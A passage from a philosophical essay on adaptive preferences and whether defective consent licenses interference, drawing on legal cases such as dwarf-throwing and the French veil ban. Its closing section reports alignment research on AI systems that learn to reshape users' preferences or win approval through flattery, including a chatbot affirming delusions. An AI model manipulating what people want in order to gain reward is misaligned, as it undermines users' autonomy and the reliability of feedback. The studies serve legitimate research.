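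Terlazzo's test has the advantage of suggesting something to do for the wife besides arguing with her. If she lacked good alternatives, other people can try to provide some. Terlazzo distinguishes adults, who may already have adaptive preferences that deserve respect, from children, who are still forming theirs. The wife's daughters could therefore grow up with better options even if she never changes her mind. The BMJ's *Before we judge the preference* (2026) recommends a similar approach in medical ethics, which is to ask how a preference came to make sense in someone's circumstances, whether they realistically have meaningful alternatives, and if not, what would have to change to make other options livable. The answers need not point to a single course of action.

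Somebody still has to decide which alternatives are valuable. Suppose the only other life the wife seriously considered was in a religious order that fasts. Whether she had a good alternative then depends on whether convent life has value, whatever she thought of it herself. A person can also lack alternatives through nobody's fault. A woman on a remote island may have had no real alternative to fishing, and it seems harsh to say that her contentment with it is not her own.

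### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch credits Terlazzo with the idea of judging a preference by the moral quality of the circumstances that shaped it. His own test is whether those circumstances were unjust, meaning that they violated the person's rights or entitlements. If unjust circumstances shaped a preference in the appropriate way, it is less than fully autonomous. The hungry wife wants to go short of food because her community routinely wrongs her. The preference of the woman who fishes may not come from any such wrong, and that of Aesop's fox does not, since nobody owed it the grapes. But if the fox had been entitled to some grapes within its reach and Aesop had moved them away, its new preference for going without them would not be fully autonomous.

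Enoch argues that a woman who acts on a wish that injustice gave her is not the author of her own life, and is more like a pawn in someone else's game. He admits that he has no deeper analysis of authorship. He also accepts that the woman does not *feel* alienated from her preference, and that a preference can fall short for other reasons, such as inner conflict or ignorance. His argument will not persuade someone who finds nothing unfree about her. But it distinguishes her from the devoted wife, and it explains why hypnotising her is wrong: it violates her rights whatever she ends up wanting.

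Enoch is less sure about false moral beliefs that people acquire without suffering any injustice. Suppose a woman in a fair society reads a misguided book and becomes convinced that wives should eat last. She would be as hungry as the hungry wife and would be following the same rule. Enoch is inclined to say that such a person's autonomy need not have failed, though he doubts that this answer is satisfactory.

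The words "in the appropriate way" also need explaining. Suppose kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing, and he still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a terrible injustice and helped cause this preference, but Enoch thinks the preference may be fully autonomous because the injustice was incidental to it. He says that injustice undermines a preference's autonomy only if the shaping of the preference is sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust. He gives no rule for deciding when this is so, but assumes we can often recognise a deviant chain of causes when we see one.

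It is hard to find a rule that fits both the pianist and the robbed fox. One possible rule treats injustice as incidental if a blameless cause would have had the same effect. A man trapped by snow with the same piano would probably have come to love it too, so the pianist's preference would be his own. But the fox would also have turned against the grapes if a storm, rather than Aesop, had moved them out of reach. The rule would therefore make the fox's preference its own as well, and Enoch thinks it isn't.

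Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that helped cause it, and the more that injustice contributed compared with other causes. If the hungry wife's sisters grew up under the same rule and eat normally, her temperament probably explains more of her preference than it otherwise would. Enoch thinks her preference may still be autonomous if something else would have caused it without the injustice. He does not say how to weigh the seriousness of an injustice against how much it contributed to the preference. Someone with a demanding theory of justice may conclude that very few preferences are fully autonomous. Enoch finds this sad but not implausible, and thinks the fault would lie with politics.

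A person may also be able to make such a preference her own. The hungry wife already approves of hers, but her approval comes from the same upbringing. Enoch suggests that she may need to understand how injustice shaped her preference and then endorse it. Her motives for endorsing it must not also come from injustice. For example, she might reject the idea that wives matter less than husbands but go on eating little because fasting has become part of how she prays. This exception is sensible, since otherwise nobody could outgrow an unjust childhood. But in a case of deep oppression, it may be very hard to find a motive that the injustice did not affect.

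### Good preferences with an unjust history

Pettigrew objects that oppression sometimes gives people preferences that nobody should discount. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems by himself. The man cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. In time the shared work becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. He would now rather defeat homophobia with his allies, even if he could do it alone. Oppression closed off the option he used to prefer and he adapted, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices are nonautonomous.

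Enoch could reply that the activist has made his preference his own, since he knows how he came to it and endorses it anyway. That reply may not work for another of Pettigrew's examples. A society believes men are innately wise, so it never criticises or restrains boys, while parents correct girls who are selfish or cruel. The men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. Many of the women may never have asked where their values came from, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say they lack any autonomy.

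A defender of Enoch might say that correcting a girl for being cruel doesn't wrong her. On this view, the injustice lies in the low opinion of women behind the practice, and she would still have learned the same values if her parents had raised her brothers the same way. The injustice would then be incidental, as it was for the pianist. This answer is reasonable, but it relies even more on the phrase "in the appropriate way", which Enoch leaves largely to intuition.

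### Does the test go round in a circle?

Pettigrew also objects that we may need to know which preferences are distorted before we can tell whether a society is unjust. Imagine a society where women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward pursuing their own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred. Neither outlook is unreasonable, and everyone gets what they want. The society is oppressive only if it has distorted the women's preferences to suit their roles. But by Enoch's test, it has distorted them only if it is oppressive.

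If nothing else is wrong with the society, it is oppressive exactly when the women's preferences are distorted. It is therefore consistent to say that both claims are true or that both are false. Pettigrew suspects that there is no fact about which answer is right. If so, more research would not help to choose between them.

Enoch can avoid circularity because he defines injustice by rights and entitlements, not by whether people get what they want. He also says that the injustice cannot consist in the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. If the hungry wife has a right to enough food, we can weigh her meals to find out whether she is getting it, without first deciding whether her preference is authentic.

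But people can waive many of their rights. If the wife freely gives her dinner to her husband, he does not violate her rights by eating it. Whether she gives it freely depends on whether her preference is autonomous, so we risk circularity again. To avoid this, we can look for wrongs that happened before she formed the preference. Suppose her parents fed her less than her brothers when she was four. She was too young to waive anything, so this was an injustice whatever she thinks of it now. On Enoch's account, an earlier injustice like this, or even an earlier violation of autonomy, can explain why a later preference is not fully autonomous.

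An appeal to rights seems to avoid the circularity in the case of the hungry wife. It helps less with the society of carers, which wrongs girls if they have a right to the same range of roles as boys, but perhaps not if they have a right only to some decent role. The appeal is also still circular for anyone who thinks that people's rights depend on which of their preferences deserve satisfaction. Enoch accepts that a complete answer requires a complete theory of justice, but thinks that we can often rely on obvious injustices, and underfeeding a small girl is surely one of them.

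### The mechanism that produced the preference

Pettigrew later proposed on the Blog of the APA that what matters is *how* unjust pressure produces a preference. He compares the generous host, whose family punished him for wanting things, with a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything in their society, from films to school lessons, taught them that only a productive life has value. The host had little room to decide for himself what to want. The patient may have had more room but lacked the resources to use it, such as access to other ways of thinking.

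Pettigrew considers Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Imaginative play, which used to seem dull and repetitive, now seems a way of forming a bond. If Holt agrees to have another child, Pettigrew counts the consent as fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to what raising a child is like. He compares this with a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, in which a woman thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified, but reflects on her more carefully and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

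This helps with the cases that Enoch's test handles awkwardly. The pianist and the activist both came to value something by doing it for a long time, whereas the robbed fox learned nothing new about the grapes.

To apply the proposal to the hungry wife, we would need to know a good deal about her childhood. If her parents slapped her whenever she reached for a second helping, she may have stopped wanting one to keep out of trouble, which would make her like the host. If nobody ever suggested to her that a wife could eat as much as her husband, she is more like the patient. She may also have discovered, over twenty years of cooking, that she loves to watch her family eat, which would make her a little like Holt. All of this could be true at once, and she may not know how much each part contributed to her preference.

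The wife still differs from Holt in an important way, because Holt had lived without children before living with one, while the wife may never have known what it is like to have enough to eat. In twenty years she has had hardly a day to attend to her own pleasure in food rather than her husband's. Pettigrew could say that she lacked the resources to make up her mind, but his proposal would then come close to Terlazzo's requirement of live alternatives. He also has to say how much room a person needs to exercise agency freely, which is much of what a test of autonomy was supposed to establish. He leaves open why the pressure has to be unjust.

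### What each test requires

Every test here requires a value judgement. Frankfurt's test requires the least controversial one, but it counts the hungry wife's preference as fully her own. Anyone who disagrees has to judge her reasons, her options or how she has been treated, and will often need to know things about her past that she may not know herself.

| Test | What one needs to know | Value judgement it contains | The hungry wife's preference |
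|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether any part of her objects to the preference | Wholehearted approval makes a preference one's own | Her own |
| Tests of content | What she wants, and perhaps why | Nobody can autonomously want certain things, such as their own subordination | Not her own |
| Geuss | Whether she would keep her belief after learning why she holds it | Which conditions are good enough for reflection | Her own, unless freer discussion would change her mind |
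| Williams | Whether the power in question is the only reason she accepts it | What counts as coercive power, and as an independent reason | Undecided, but no evidence that the arrangement is just |
| Terlazzo | Which alternatives were live while she formed the preference | Which alternatives are valuable | Not fully her own, if she had no good alternative |
| Enoch | Whether injustice towards her shaped the preference, and how far | Which rights and entitlements she has | Not fully her own, unless she has since made it so |
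| Pettigrew | How unjust pressure produced the preference | How much room and which resources free agency requires | Depends on how she learned to go short |

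## If consent is defective, may someone else override it?

If the hungry wife's wish to go short is not fully her own, her neighbours might conclude that somebody should make her eat. But the premise is about how much her choice adds to her life, while the conclusion is about what other people may do to her. Enoch warns repeatedly against confusing the two. His argument runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, a life goes better if the person lives by commitments that are their own.
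2. Other people therefore have a reason not to interfere with choices that come from such commitments.
3. If injustice shaped a preference in the appropriate way, acting on it does not have this value.
4. So this particular reason against interfering becomes weaker, and may disappear.
5. Losing a reason against interfering is not the same as gaining a reason to interfere.

Anyone who wants to interfere therefore needs a separate reason. The hungry wife's malnutrition is an obvious one. Benson's student may be no more autonomous than the wife, but the time the student spends on her hair hardly justifies doing more than talking to her about it.

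Step 4 is the step critics are most likely to reject. Enoch supports it by considering when people have reason to help each other. People have some reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project, because doing so helps her shape her own life. He thinks they would have less reason to help if she wanted the project only because somebody had wronged her. As he admits, it doesn't strictly follow that they would also have less reason to stay out of her way, but his view about helping makes that more plausible.

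To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that stopping a woman's choice would prevent 8 units of harm. Three things count against interfering: her sovereignty (4), the side effects of interfering (3), and her nonalienation (6 if the preference is her own, 0 if it isn't).

| | Nonalienation | Sovereignty | Side effects | Total against interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is her own | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
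| Injustice certainly shaped it | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| There is a 60% chance that injustice shaped it | 2.4 | 4 | 3 | 9.4 |

Preventing the harm outweighs the reasons against interfering only if it is certain that injustice shaped her preference. If the choice were harmless, interfering would be wrong in every row, because there would be no harm to prevent. Enoch doesn't make calculations like these, and nobody knows how to measure the quantities.

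### What still protects her choice

Sovereignty is the most important protection left, because ignoring a woman's answer would still violate it. Enoch adds that sovereignty matters especially in politics. But he suggests that once we know it is the only kind of autonomy at stake, we can perhaps accept somewhat weaker reasons for overriding it.

Interference also usually succeeds only in part, and it can hurt the people it is meant to help. A state that jails polygamous husbands may leave their wives with no income and with children whom the community shuns. Enoch thinks such considerations often settle whether to interfere, whatever one believes about autonomy.

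Officials will seldom know for certain what caused a preference. If they misjudge a woman who has accepted the best of several bad options, a ban takes that option away from her. Enoch therefore recommends modesty, though he notes that leaving people alone isn't always the cautious choice. If the hungry wife is close to starving, doing nothing could be riskier. Laws also have to be fairly general. It may be wise to protect nearly everyone's choices, including some that are not autonomous, if the alternative is to let officials decide case by case whose choices count.

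People also disagree about what is unjust. Many liberals think that a community wrongs girls if it raises them for polygamy, and many members of the community deny it. Some philosophers hold that a state should stay neutral on such questions. Enoch rejects this requirement, but he thinks that people who have to live together must sometimes compromise about justice, without pretending to be neutral. The state also has duties before anyone makes a bad choice. If it owes its citizens the conditions for an autonomous life, it has failed the hungry wife before she makes any choice about eating.

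### Coercion in the name of a real self

It is risky to skip this weighing by saying that the wife, deep down, wants to eat. Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* traces how that thought can end in tyranny. It begins harmlessly, with a person who wants to be their own master. They notice that their passions sometimes master them, so they start to see themselves as divided into a higher, rational self and a lower one. Then somebody identifies the higher self with something larger than the person, such as a church, a class or a state. Its leaders can then force people to obey and claim to be freeing them.

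Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he objected to treating what a person *would* choose, if they were different, as what they do choose, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". In a 1962 television interview, which appears with the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he allowed that people must have certain things they need whether or not they want them, but insisted that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". An official who makes the hungry wife eat should therefore admit to overriding her.

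Enoch's work on hypothetical consent supports Berlin here. According to an objection Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument, if the unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already justifies giving her blood, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. He thinks the objection fails in some cases, because what people would agree to can reflect their deepest commitments. But the hungry wife's deepest commitments require her to eat less than she needs. We can predict that she would agree to eat only if we imagine her with different commitments, and then the only justification left for feeding her is that hunger is bad for her.

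Lukes thinks the powerful can shape what people want, but he denies that this view makes him a paternalist. In a passage Enoch quotes, Lukes grants that talk of false consciousness evokes bad memories and can sound patronising, but finds "nothing inherently illiberal or paternalist" in it. When he says an employer has misled its workers, he is accusing the employer, and it doesn't follow that anyone else may make the workers' decisions for them.

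Lukes is right about the logic, but his reply is less reassuring about what people do with the diagnosis, as the history of Lenin's party shows. A sociologist who thinks that workers have misunderstood their interests can only publish that view, whereas a ruling party can use the police to impose it. Berlin's warning applies most strongly to people who have power and also claim to know what others really want, because they can treat every protest as evidence of delusion.

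### Can a democracy overrule its own citizens' wants?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a democratic government need not simply give people what their private choices suggest they want. The law has already helped to shape those wants, so a government can't discover what people would want without the law's influence. He drew on research on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In one experiment, students who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while other students would pay only about $3 for one. Similarly, residents may seem to value clean air less if the law gives factories a right to pollute than if it gives residents a right to clean air.

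Sunstein argued in *Democracy and Shifting Preferences* (1993) that a government could sometimes override private consumption choices in three kinds of cases. In the first, citizens reach a collective judgement that conflicts with their private habits, as when people who mostly watch comedies vote to fund serious broadcasting. In the second, poor opportunities or unjust conditions have shaped what people want. In the third, people are harming their future selves, for example through addiction. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a reply to Sunstein, discusses these three kinds of cases.

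The broadcasting case is fairly easy, since the same people vote for the programmes and ignore them. They have bound themselves, much as a couple do when they marry. Cases involving unjust conditions are harder, because the people who pass the law may not be the people whose wants it overrides. Working women who press for a law against sex discrimination are trying to change the conditions that shaped their own ambitions, but it is hard to call it self-government when a parliament of men decides that housewives want the wrong things.

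Sunstein relies on public deliberation to prevent abuse. In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash is more worried about "libertarian paternalism", a later theory that Sunstein developed with the economist Richard Thaler. It recommends steering people towards better choices without forbidding the others. Qizilbash objects that the theory appeals to what people would want if they were very well informed and rational. No official can find out what that is, so the theory gives little practical guidance, yet in principle it could justify intervention in a great many cases.

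Justifying a policy by the approval it later receives is also risky. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* points out that governments often affect which preferences people form. If officials ban something and people come to approve of the ban, the ban may have produced the approval, as the surveys around Ontario's smoking ban suggest. The article instead justifies paternalism by democratic deliberation and by goods that people need for almost any plan of life. This would support feeding the hungry wife more readily than changing her views about marriage. But Sunstein's point about the law's influence still applies to a government that refuses to intervene, since it leaves people with wants that its earlier laws helped to create.

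### Massachusetts, 1895

In November 1895 Massachusetts asked its voters whether women should be able to vote in town and city elections. Women who qualified to vote for school committees could also take part, but the result would not bind the legislature. The count was very lopsided:

| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 32% |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96% |

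The Man Suffrage Association, which campaigned against the change, had advised women who opposed it to stay at home. Opponents of suffrage then used the women who had not voted as evidence for their side. They widely argued that fewer than four women in a hundred wanted the vote, because only 22,204 of some 575,000 who could have registered had voted yes.

The people who judged these women's consent were mostly campaigners and male politicians, and they took silence to mean contentment. But women could have stayed at home for many reasons. Some followed the campaign's advice, some had husbands who disapproved, and some saw little point in a vote that would change nothing. Many were probably indifferent. The 96% is also a poor measure of what women in general wanted, because the women who registered were not typical.

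A suffragist might have said that indifferent women had adapted to a life without politics, but her case for the vote didn't depend on proving it. Letting women vote overrides nobody's wish to stay at home, whereas refusing the vote overrides the wishes of every woman who wants it. Anti-suffragists replied that voting would become a duty, and that a minority had no right to impose it on women who didn't want it. This objection has some merit, since a new right can change what people expect of everyone. But declining to vote once a year is a small burden compared with being unable to vote at all.

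Legislators kept rejecting municipal suffrage for women, and Massachusetts women did not get it until the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution in 1920. Elster's complaint about the fox applies here whether or not the women's preferences were defective, because even if most of them were really indifferent to the vote, that would not have justified denying it to the rest.

### A thrown man's dignity

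In October 1991 a discotheque in Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, planned an evening of dwarf-throwing, in which customers compete to throw a very short man in protective clothing onto a mattress. According to Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, such shows came to France from the English-speaking world, particularly Australia. The mayor banned the event, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another a few months later. Manuel Wackenheim, the man the customers threw, joined the organiser in challenging the bans.

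An administrative court in Versailles ruled for them, holding that even if the show violated human dignity, the mayor could not ban it without special local circumstances. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed this ruling in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995). It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have a duty to protect, and that using a disabled person as a projectile violated that dignity by its nature. The judges acknowledged that Wackenheim had taken part freely, for pay and with safety precautions, but still held that the ban was lawful.

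In a programme for the decision's thirtieth anniversary, the town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) celebrated it as the first to make dignity a component of public order. French mayors ordinarily use their public-order powers to protect things like safety and health. Stirn (2024), a former senior judge of the court that made the decision, concedes in his lecture *Le principe de dignité de la personne humaine* that combining dignity with public order may seem puzzling.

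The court overrode Wackenheim's consent without calling it defective. It treated dignity as something he could not waive, so it had no need to ask what had shaped his wishes. This avoids the insult of telling him he doesn't know his own mind. But it also lets a court override a fully autonomous choice, and leaves judges to decide what dignity requires. Wackenheim took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, where he argued that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The Committee found in 2002 that the ban did not discriminate against him.

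Wackenheim's complaint is strong if being thrown was the best work available to him. He had chosen it over unemployment, and the ban took away that option without giving him another. The best defence of the ban is that it may protect other people. If such shows encourage drunken customers to pick up short people in the street, those people have not consented. That would be a reason to stop the show even if nobody doubted Wackenheim's autonomy, but the court did not base its decision on that risk.

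### A veil that the wearer defended

In 2010 France banned, in public places, clothing that conceals the face. Women who broke the law risked a fine of up to 150 euros, a citizenship course, or both. Anyone who forced a woman to cover her face risked up to a year in prison and a fine of 30,000 euros.

In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a young French Muslim who sometimes wore the full-face veil, depending on her spiritual feelings. She said that neither her husband nor anyone else in her family pressured her to wear it, and she was willing to show her face when officials needed to identify her. The French government argued, among other things, that the veil was incompatible with equality between men and women.

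The Court rejected this argument. It accepted that a state could forbid people to force women to cover their faces. But it held that a state could not invoke gender equality to ban a practice that women like the applicant defended as an exercise of their own rights, since otherwise it could "protect" people from their own freedoms. According to the case summary published by Lexploria, the Court also denied that human dignity could justify a blanket ban, because the veil expressed a cultural identity even if it might look strange to many people.

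The judges took the applicant at her word. Their standard resembles Narayan's, which requires others to respect the choices of ordinary adults whom nobody is literally coercing. A follower of Stoljar would ask whether the applicant had absorbed an oppressive norm about women's modesty, but the Court did not investigate this. That was probably wise, because the Court had no reliable way to find out and its ruling would apply to women it had never met.

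The applicant lost anyway. According to its press release, *French ban on the wearing in public of clothing*, the Court agreed that the ban made women give up an important part of their identity, and that France could have protected public safety by requiring them to show their faces when necessary. But it deferred to what it called a "choice of society" and accepted the government's remaining argument, about the minimum requirements of "living together". As Yeginsu and Elliott explain it, other people's right to the possibility of face-to-face contact outweighed the women's right to express their religion by wearing the veil.

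The Court refused to override the applicant's consent for her own good but let France override it for the sake of other people. The government had estimated that only about 1,900 women in the country wore the full-face veil, so nearly everyone else made the "choice of society" for them. Two of the seventeen judges dissented, arguing that nobody has a right to contact with people who don't want it. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found in other cases that the same law violated women's freedom of religion.

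### From a new option to a ban

The French law gave officials a fairly blunt choice between punishing the women and punishing the people who coerced them. Most situations allow many gentler responses. Suppose the hungry wife's husband needs a kidney, and she offers him one of hers because she believes a wife's body belongs to her husband.

| Response | What it might involve | What she can still decide |
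|---|---|---|
| Widen options | The hospital offers him dialysis or looks for another donor | Everything |
| Inform | A doctor tells her the risks while her husband is out of the room | Everything |
| Discuss | A nurse asks why she thinks it should be her | Everything, though she may feel pressed |
| Delay | The hospital makes her wait a month | Whether to donate, but not when |
| Refuse to assist | A surgeon declines to remove the kidney | Whether to look for another surgeon |
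| Prohibit | The law forbids wives to donate to their husbands | Nothing |

Nobody has to know where her wish came from before offering dialysis. If she wanted to donate only because there was no alternative, she can change her mind, and if she truly wants to donate, she still can. Giving her information is similar. It won't help much if she already knows the risks and believes it is her duty to take them, but it won't do much harm either.

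Discussion can address the belief itself. Two ways to do this are Khader's method of working out changes together with the people concerned and Meyers's idea of asking women to imagine other lives. Whoever asks the questions has to be willing to hear that the wife has thought about it and still wants to donate. If the nurse keeps asking until the wife gives the answer the nurse prefers, the conversation has become a kind of pressure.

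Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge steers people without removing any options, for example by giving the wife a form on which "do not donate" is already ticked. In *How nudging upsets autonomy*, Enoch argues that a good nudge need not violate either sovereignty or nonalienation. The wife still makes the final decision, and the result may even match her deepest commitments. But her making the final decision isn't why it matches them, since the form helped produce the result. A nudge may therefore seem milder than a conversation while giving her a smaller role in the decision. It may also work without her noticing, as Elster said adaptation does.

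Delay is useful when a wish may be temporary or the person is about to learn something relevant. In Enoch's bridge example, it may be right to hold the walker back until an interpreter can warn her. But a preference shaped by deep oppression will not usually change in a month, and delay can amount to refusal because the husband may die while the hospital waits.

Surgeons who refuse to operate are also deciding how they themselves will act. Enoch's point about helping friends suggests that they have less reason to assist with a choice that injustice has shaped, so a refusal needs less justification than a ban. A refusal leaves the wife free to go to another surgeon, but if the only surgeon within two hundred miles refuses, she is no better off than under a ban.

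A ban requires the most confidence, because it applies to every wife, including one who offers a kidney out of love in a marriage of equals. It also needs a reason that would hold even if some wives were choosing autonomously, such as a serious danger to them or to others. Supporters of a ban must decide whom to punish. A law against pressing a wife to donate would protect her from her husband's threats and leave her free to make the offer herself.

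## How does AI alignment research treat preferences that AI can shape?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, even if she later begs it to order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it could keep nagging her about vegetables or soothe her worries until she no longer minds what she eats. Soothing works better, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The developers would cite her satisfaction as proof that the assistant works, but the assistant helped to cause it by changing what she cares about. Elster made a similar complaint about the fox that stops wanting the grapes it cannot reach.

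AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict these preferences, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with that model. A chatbot can score well by giving better answers or by giving answers that make people approve of worse ones. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, and training reinforces whatever wins approval, so the chatbot can learn to do the second without intending to manipulate anybody.

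Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gave an early warning about adaptive preferences when he considered whether an AI system should follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. One of his objections draws on Sen's point that deprived people may come to want less. A system that learned from their choices would learn from data that discrimination had already distorted. Gabriel also doubted that it would be enough to follow the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational, since such people could still want to harm themselves. He preferred to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

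Gabriel worried about preferences that deprivation had shaped before any AI system observed them. Alice's assistant poses a further difficulty because it shapes her preferences itself.

### A reward that changes with the person

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes, so it can't represent a person who changes their mind.

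Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind. The system's actions affect both the next θ and the next state of the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. A person can therefore rate the same event highly on Monday and poorly on Friday. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want cannot reliably separate them. The model therefore treats a walker who learns that a bridge is unstable much like someone whose preferences have changed.

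In the simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them and scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0, and that the system runs for five days:

| | Original Bob's verdict | Converted Bob's verdict | Sum of the scores Bob gives each day |
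|---|---|---|---|
| Show a theory every day | −500 | 500 | 300 |
| Never show one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob ranks the outcomes in opposite orders before and after his conversion. If the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, it loses 100 on the first day, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third. A smaller gain only delays this. If the converted Bob scored each theory at 10, the system would come out ahead from the twelfth day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for permanent changes between two states of mind. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than the system could ever get from them before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

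The total of 300 assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is doubtful. A utilitarian who compares satisfaction before and after the Industrial Revolution has to make a similar assumption. Letting the original Bob object more strongly wouldn't help, because if he lowered his score to −1,000, the converted Bob could raise his in reply, and so on without end. The example shows that this kind of training can reward a system for changing people, but not how often real systems do it.

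### Eight definitions of an aligned system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for, using the cases of Bob and Derek. Bob has not yet seen any conspiracy theories. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
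| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
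| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | That of one self, chosen in advance as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

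Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to real-time reward. The usual chatbot training is more like final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Going by what a person wanted at the start can preserve harmful preferences. If a user was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, it would keep him one, and a therapy chatbot might encourage a client's unhealthy ways of thinking because he once endorsed them. Asking again every month might not help, since the user would repeat the preference that the system had kept in place. Systems optimized only for the short term have a different fault. A news service optimized for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one optimized over a longer period can take account of readers'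 later loss of trust.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men without anyone having to decide which self is correct. But in many settings they allow the system to do almost nothing, even though people use tutors and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

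They also find that mathematics alone cannot determine which influence is bad. They keep the structure of Bob's example but replace the conspiracy theories with an AI personal trainer, which nudges a tired client who later becomes energised. Many people will think the later self is the better judge. The model includes each self's scores for the outcomes, but not the factors used to test authenticity, such as whether the person had good alternatives or whether injustice shaped the preference.

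This omission matters in the case of the hungry wife. Suppose an assistant could lead her to want an equal household. ParetoUD would forbid this because her present self would score it badly, even though her later self would score it well. Her having adopted the rule that men eat first as her own would in effect prevent the change. The assistant could still help the family find more food if both selves would welcome that, which is close to what Khader's development worker might suggest.

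### Conversations that people rate highly

There is now some evidence that people approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. AI models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a test, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

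Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed that a conspiracy was stalking them or that they were prophets. Milder cases were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the personal conversations, people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent the messages word for word.

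Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a model that developers had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. So developers who train a chatbot on ratings like these may reward it for disempowering answers, much as Carroll and colleagues feared. But the ratings don't prove that users had come to want something new. Some may have enjoyed the flattery, and others may have a settled wish to let someone else decide.

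The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. People had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none. Regret can show that a person acted against their values, but a person whose values had been changed by a conversation would probably have nothing to regret, and would be more likely to thank Claude than to complain.

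### Telling a change of mind from noise

People's moral choices also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session.

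When people saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were least consistent when the considerations on each side were evenly balanced. Some also relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, in which case it probably shouldn't. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

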